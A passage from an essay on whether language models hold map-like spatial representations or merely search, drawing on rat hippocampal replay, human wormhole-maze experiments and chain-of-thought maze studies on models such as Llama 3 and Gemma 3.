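Gemma 3 27B was tested in both this study and the one by Qin and colleagues, with apparently opposite results. It built a structure from two sentences about a family and used it to answer several kinds of question, but it made little use of a grid that was plainly visible in its activations. The tasks differ in size, and the family prompts stated each relationship outright, whereas the walks never name a direction. A link graph shows only which words are neighbours, so a model with nothing else can't tell "one row down" from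 "one column across". To follow the rule, it has to work out how all the links fit together on the grid. A model that mostly stores links could therefore do well on families and badly on these rules, although that wouldn't explain why it also had trouble naming a neighbour once the walk was in the user's message.

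## Does searching count against having a map?

A language model that mostly stores links has to join them into a route after the question arrives, so it will often appear to be searching. It can still have a map. A satellite navigation system stores a detailed road map and still searches it every time the driver enters a destination, because finding a route takes both the map and the search.

Even with the coordinate map of the nine rooms, producing a route required a search. On this view, "map or search?" is a false choice, because a map stores information and a search is one way of using it.

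A system can avoid searching only if it has done the work in advance. If it had stored the distance between every pair of rooms, it could get from E to I by always entering the neighbouring room with the shortest remaining distance. For nine rooms, it would have to store 36 distances instead of eight corridors. For a 20 by 20 building with every door open, it would have to store 79,800 distances instead of 760 corridors, and one new door could change many of them. A system that searches a link graph may just have the kind of map that is smaller and easier to update.

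### Searching a list that someone else supplied

The best reply to this objection is that every search does need something to search over, but that something can be outside the model. A model that follows corridors by rereading the prompt is searching a record the experimenter supplied. *Non-Euclidean navigation* separates steering towards things in view from finding the way to goals out of sight, and argues that finding the way entails some knowledge of the environment. A model with all the corridors in its prompt always has the layout in view. It is like a visitor reading the floor plan in the lobby, who can work out any route but may get lost once the plan is out of sight. A caretaker who has worked in the building for years doesn't need the plan, and can also say which rooms share a wall or which door to lock to close off a wing.

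So if a model holds a layout, it should still be able to use it after the description is removed, and for other tasks too. The first requirement is hard to apply to language models because deleting the description also deletes the activations over it. Every model would then fail unless it had learned the layout in training or written notes. A fairer test would let the model read the description and some further text, then block its attention to only the description. If it could still find routes, the activations over the later text must contain enough of the layout to find them. If it couldn't, it might still have had a layout in the activations over the description, where Qin and colleagues found the family structure.

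The reply explains why finding routes from a list in the prompt is weak evidence for an internal map, but it gives no reason to treat the search as evidence against one. Animals are a useful comparison because they have no prompt to reread. If they search for a route to a goal they can't see, they must be searching something they remember.

### Rats that hesitate at junctions

Rats sometimes stop at a junction and look back and forth before choosing a path, and sometimes run straight through. In the 1930s, psychologists named the hesitation "vicarious trial and error", which implied that the rat was thinking about the future (Redish, 2016, *Vicarious trial and error*).

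Later researchers looked for signs of this in the brain. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can estimate which location their activity represents. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, did this in one part of the hippocampus while rats ran mazes with T-shaped junctions. As a rat made its decision, the estimated location swept ahead of it, first down one path and then down the other. Similar sweeps occurred as rats recovered from errors.

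Decoding, like probing, doesn't show that the rat uses this activity to choose. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, came closer to a causal test by damaging the hippocampus, which made rats choose less accurately in a task where the correct location kept reversing. But a lesion, like setting part of a network to zero, removes everything the region does, not just the sweeps.

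Intact rats in the same study hesitated more before they had found the reward than on later trials. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* describes a similar pattern in a task with two choices in a row. On eight of their first ten laps, rats hesitated more at the first junction than they did after lap 50. The original abstract gave the wrong direction for one result, and the *Corrigendum* (Hasz and Redish, 2018) states that hesitation at the first junction decreased as rats repeated a choice. At the second junction, hesitation increased only after something unexpected happened.

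These results count against treating an effortless answer as a sign of a map. The rats hesitated most when they had something to work out, and least on familiar runs that habit could explain. A model that gives a route at once may be more like a rat on a familiar run. For example, the taxi network trained on shortest paths gave nearly perfect routes without any written search, but it usually failed after a single forced turn.

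### Looking ahead to a remembered goal

A sweep down the two arms of a familiar junction could replay runs that the rat has often made. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, used a task that required new routes. Four rats looked for liquid chocolate in an open arena two metres square with 36 wells. The chocolate alternated between a "home" well, which changed each day, and other wells that the rats could not predict. The rats reached the home well sooner and by shorter paths than the others, so they must have remembered where it was. For the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable wells never repeated, so every trip home began from a new place.

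The researchers recorded from up to 250 cells at once. While a rat stood still, bursts of activity lasting about a tenth of a second on average traced paths of between 40 centimetres and 2 metres across the arena. When the rat was away from home, the paths ended at the home well more often than anywhere else. They matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, including during the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere else, the paths matched that route instead, and the home well appeared in them less.

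The rats therefore had a record of the arena that they could use for many pairs of start and goal, including new ones, but it is less clear that they were searching. The arena had no inner walls, so a straight line always led home, and Pfeiffer and Foster say that nobody knew whether such sequences could find a way around barriers. A sequence that runs directly to the goal may also depict a route that the rat has already chosen. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* describes another result that could reflect either a search or a route already chosen. In a maze with two choices, once rats were choosing correctly more than 85% of the time, the sequences just before a choice depicted the correct path more often than the wrong one. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, sequences in the three seconds before animals set off differed depending on where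 they were about to go.

Following a new route may not always require the hippocampus, either. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports an exception in its title, and its introduction mentions simpler strategies, such as heading for a particular landmark.

### People in a maze with wormholes

Experiments with people have gone further in testing what kind of map a navigator searches. In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017) had volunteers wearing headsets walk around a virtual hedge maze and learn the locations of eight objects. For 20 of the 39 volunteers, no flat map could represent the maze correctly, because it contained two invisible "wormholes". Anyone who walked through one appeared 6 or 10 metres away in the maze, turned by 90 degrees, with no visible jump.

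In training, everyone also walked to each object from a central home point along a direct corridor without a wormhole, so they had enough information to learn its true position. Then half of each group had to walk from one object to another through the corridors. For the other half, the maze vanished when they reached the first object, and they had to walk straight to where they remembered the second one. People with a consistent map should have headed for the second object's true position, whereas people who relied on the lengths and angles of the paths they had walked should have been off by 45 degrees because of the wormholes.

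| Measure | Ordinary maze | Wormhole maze |
|---|---|---|
| Training trials needed per object | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| Trips that took the wormhole route, or its equivalent | 28% | 84% |
| Average length of route | 12.27 m | 6.36 m |
| Average error of shortcuts, in the direction of the wormhole | 4° | 37° |
| Mismatch between the shortcuts there and back | 9° | 75° |

The last row is the clearest evidence against a consistent map. If each object has one position, the direction from the cactus to the bookcase must be exactly opposite the direction from the bookcase to the cactus. In the wormhole maze, the two directions were off from opposite by 75 degrees on average. Yet nobody in the experiment reported noticing anything odd about the space.

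A second experiment tested 11 people on targets that had an object on each side. In 66% of 44 comparisons, people placed the target on the wrong side of one of its neighbours. Only one of the 11 had noticed any "wrinkles" in the maze.

Warren and colleagues conclude that people learn a labelled graph and, when they need a shortcut, work it out by adding up the lengths and turns along a route through the graph. Chrastil and Warren found that people typically chose the shortest path in metres over longer ones with the same number of links, which supports the claim about lengths. In *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge*, Ericson and Warren (2020) later compared the graph with three alternatives, including a consistent map and a record of which regions border each other, and again favoured the graph.

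A merely blurry map would scatter people's shortcuts but would not pull them all towards the wormholes. A distorted map is harder to exclude. Warren and colleagues argue that averaging an object's two positions would produce about half the full error, whereas the actual errors were 83% to 94% of it. They also reject a map based on sight alone, because people who have only seen a maze can hardly take shortcuts across it. But these volunteers had both seen and walked the maze, and a map stretched to fit their walked paths might produce similar errors.

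The same idea could help test language models. Suppose the door between H and I is open and the prompt describes the corridor from B to C as twice as long as the others. The northern route from E, through A, B, C and F, then puts I one row south and two columns east of E, while the route through G and H puts it one row south and only one column east. A model with a single coordinate map should place I in one position. A model that adds up links might give either answer, depending on which route it follows, and an experimenter could steer it by asking about one of the routes first. A model might also point out the conflict, which the people in the first experiment never did.

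### How strict should the definition be?

The wormhole results show how much depends on the definition of a map. Warren and colleagues say that a map with coordinates must at least have distances that obey a few rules. If d(X, Y) is the distance from X to Y, then for any places X, Y and Z:

- d(X, X) = 0, and d(X, Y) is greater than 0 if X and Y are different places
- d(X, Y) = d(Y, X)
- d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z)

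Breaking these rules is evidence against a system having coordinates, but obeying them doesn't show that it has any. The corridor counts between the nine rooms obey all three rules, even though H and I are seven moves apart.

If a map must have consistent coordinates, as Peer and colleagues use the term, then the volunteers had no map, on Warren and colleagues' account. They still learned the maze, found short routes and took rough shortcuts. It would be odd to fault a language model for lacking something that people may do without. At the other extreme, if any record of links that helps with planning counts as a map, so does the list of corridors in the prompt. The definition of a map-like representation falls between these extremes, since it includes a labelled graph in someone's memory but excludes a list that the model only rereads.

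Whichever definition of a map experimenters prefer, they have to rule out simpler explanations for correct routes. Warren and colleagues cite several papers, including Bennett's *Do animals have cognitive maps?* (1996), for the point that familiar routes, landmarks or views may explain shortcuts that look new. The lamp above the food box in Tolman's experiment was such a landmark. For language models, the simpler explanations include routes memorised in training and a rule of always heading towards the goal.

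### Planning once and reusing the plan

People also search less when a layout repeats itself. In *Cognitive maps are generative programs*, Kryven, Curtis and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people a series of 21 grid mazes built from repeated units. Each maze had a hidden exit, and cells were revealed as they came into the player's line of sight. People tended to search one unit completely before moving to the next, using the same plan in each, even where a less orderly path would have led to the exit sooner on average. They earned no bonus for short paths, so they may have had little reason to look for a better plan.

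Suppose four copies of the nine-room building stand in a row, and someone has to get from A to I in each. Four separate searches would visit 36 rooms. Someone who notices the repetition can search nine rooms and use the same route four times. They would have one plan and the knowledge that the buildings were alike, though crossing the last three without searching might suggest that they had a map of all four. If a door opened between H and I in the third building only, they might still take six moves from G to I there instead of two.

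People solving ordinary mazes may search step by step too. Kim and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people's gaze followed the structure of a maze and switched between depth-first and breadth-first search depending on the maze's complexity. Step-by-step search alone would therefore not distinguish models from people, contrary to the assumption behind MazeBench's comparison.

### A map in the chain of thought

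In their own 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues used the term "cognitive map" for the branching search that a model writes before its route. They asked their models, all trained from Llama 3 8B, either to give the whole route at once or to move one step at a time, for up to 200 steps. After each step, they told the model its position and which moves were safe. The ranges below cover searches written from the start and from the goal.

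| What the model did | Correct, whole route at once | Reached the goal, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the moves | 19.0% | 32.1% |
| Wrote the correct path first | 25.2% to 26.5% | 28.7% to 33.9% |
| Wrote a branching search, marking dead ends | 58.5% to 70.5% | 85.4% to 88.5% |
| Wrote a branching search without marking them | 61.8% to 76.5% | 72.4% to 81.6% |
| Explored depth-first | Not applicable | 94.5% |

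In the last row, a model trained to explore depth-first reached the goal most often, but it walked much further. Kim and colleagues say its number of steps grew with the square of the length of the shortest route, while the models with written maps stayed close to the shortest route. In the nine-room building, a depth-first explorer going from A to I might try the southern rooms first. It would visit D, E, G and H, return to A, then walk through B, C and F to I, taking 12 moves instead of four.

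Both models search, although Kim and colleagues describe this as a choice between planning with a cognitive map and exploring. One model searches in text before it moves, and the other searches by moving. Searching in text first saves steps because dead ends use only tokens, but the model has to work out from the description which moves are possible. The exploring model is told this at every step, which may help explain why it succeeds more often. The comparison therefore shows the tradeoffs between two ways of searching, and has little to do with whether either model has a map.

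Kim and colleagues also found that prompting couldn't replace this training. Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and o1 produced nothing useful by this method, even with up to four examples. Those models are now old, and on MazeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did write out a maze before searching it.

### Does a written layout count as the model's map?

The case for counting a layout on the page as a map is that it can do everything a layout in memory can do. Someone who draws a plan of a building and uses it to find their way has a map, even if they couldn't manage without the paper. A drawing of the nine rooms can also show relations that aren't stated in the prompt, such as H being next to I, and the model can use the drawing for every later question.

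The case against is that the text lies outside the network and may have been written only to answer one question. The model may also fail to use it. In *From Hallucination to Grounding*, Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave distances that didn't match the coordinates it had written down. People's drawings can mislead too. In the wormhole experiment, volunteers willingly sketched flat plans of a maze that no flat plan could represent, and none of the sketches had crossing paths. The shortcuts they took revealed conflicts that their drawings didn't show.

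The four marks help to separate the cases:

| | Serves many pairs | Yields unstated relations | One changed link alters every affected route | Answers depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written search from A to I | Possibly, if the model reuses its entries | New routes, but not positions unless it records them | Only if the model revises the search | Has to be tested |
| Drawing of the nine rooms with walls | Yes | New routes, directions and straight-line distances | Yes, if the model consults the drawing each time | Has to be tested |

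Kim and colleagues' written searches belong in the first row. A drawing is a better candidate for a map, provided that the model uses it. To test this, an experimenter could delete the list of corridors, open the door between H and I in the drawing, and ask the model for the distances between all 36 pairs of rooms. If the model uses the drawing, exactly seven distances should change.

Kryven and colleagues built a system that has to use the written layout. They gave GPT-4 the grid of a maze and asked it for a short Python program that would roughly redraw the grid from repeated pieces. A separate planner then planned the search of each piece once and reused that plan wherever the piece appeared. This system predicted people's paths better than planners that ignored the repetition. The language model writes the map and another program uses it, so the map belongs to the whole system more than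 to the model.

A drawing that passes the four tests is probably best described as a map that the model has made and uses, but it lasts only as long as the text. The drawing doesn't show that the model had a layout before it began to draw. To test that, an experimenter could ask for the direction from H to I and allow only a one-word answer. If the model gets this wrong but answers correctly after drawing the rooms, it probably worked out the layout as it drew.
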